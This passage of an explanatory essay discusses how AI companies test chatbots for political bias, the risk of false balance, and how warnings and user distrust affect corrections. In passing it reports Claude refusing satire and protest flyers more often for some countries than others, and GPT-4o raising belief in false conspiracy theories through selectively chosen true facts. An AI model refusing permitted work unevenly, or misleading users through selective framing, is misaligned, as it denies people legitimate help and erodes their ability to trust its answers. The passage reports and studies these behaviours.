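Both companies also publish tests of political even-handedness. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favor of each American party's health policy. Another model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, and refused 3% of the requests. Anthropic released the test so that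 others could run it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to highly partisan. The test covers five faults, including refusing a political question without a good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

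A model can score well on such a test and still show the unequal treatment that critics complain about. In the Oversight Board's audit a few months later, the same Claude model refused satire and protest flyers far more often for some countries than for others. Anthropic's test would not have picked this up because it concentrates on American politics. Tests that outsiders design are therefore more convincing than a company's own, however careful the company was.

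Even-handedness can lead to false balance. If a chatbot presents two sides as equally strong when the evidence favors one, it avoids accusations of bias by misleading people. In the experiment with accurate arguments, GPT-4o was told to use only true claims, but it still raised belief in mostly false conspiracy theories by 4.6 points because it could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. A chatbot that gave half of every answer to each side could mislead people in the same way without saying anything false.

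Askell and Carlsmith limit balance to questions on which informed people disagree, and they want Claude to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't like it. Deciding which questions qualify for balance is difficult. The origin of COVID-19 and the safety of its vaccines are both politically contested, but the evidence on vaccine safety is much more settled. A company that misjudges which questions qualify will either mislead its users or give them a legitimate complaint about bias.

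### Warnings and distrustful users

Answering with a specific warning, as a model could for the VAERS question, is often better than refusing, and Chatbot Arena voters minded it much less. General warnings can do more harm. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. A chatbot that constantly warned people about misinformation could therefore lead them to doubt its correct answers. A warning about a specific weakness in specific evidence seems less likely to cause such doubt, although the study did not test warnings from chatbots.

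A company can probably acknowledge bias in general terms without the damage that a partisan accusation does. DiGiuseppe and Robison told one group that language models have biases which AI companies try to correct, without saying which side the biases favored. That group learned significantly more from ChatGPT's corrections than people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Someone who already believes the accusation may not be reassured by a company's acknowledgment, because they distrust the company.

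The same limit applies to every remedy that depends on taking the company's word. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found in an online experiment that how credible people considered ChatGPT's answers on climate change depended mainly on the people themselves, including whether they already accepted the scientific consensus. Conversations about conspiracy theories also worked better on people who trusted AI and institutions more. But in the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated that the conversations still lowered belief by about 10 points among people with minimal trust in AI. Evidence that users can check themselves will probably reassure the most suspicious users more than any account of how carefully a company chose its rules.
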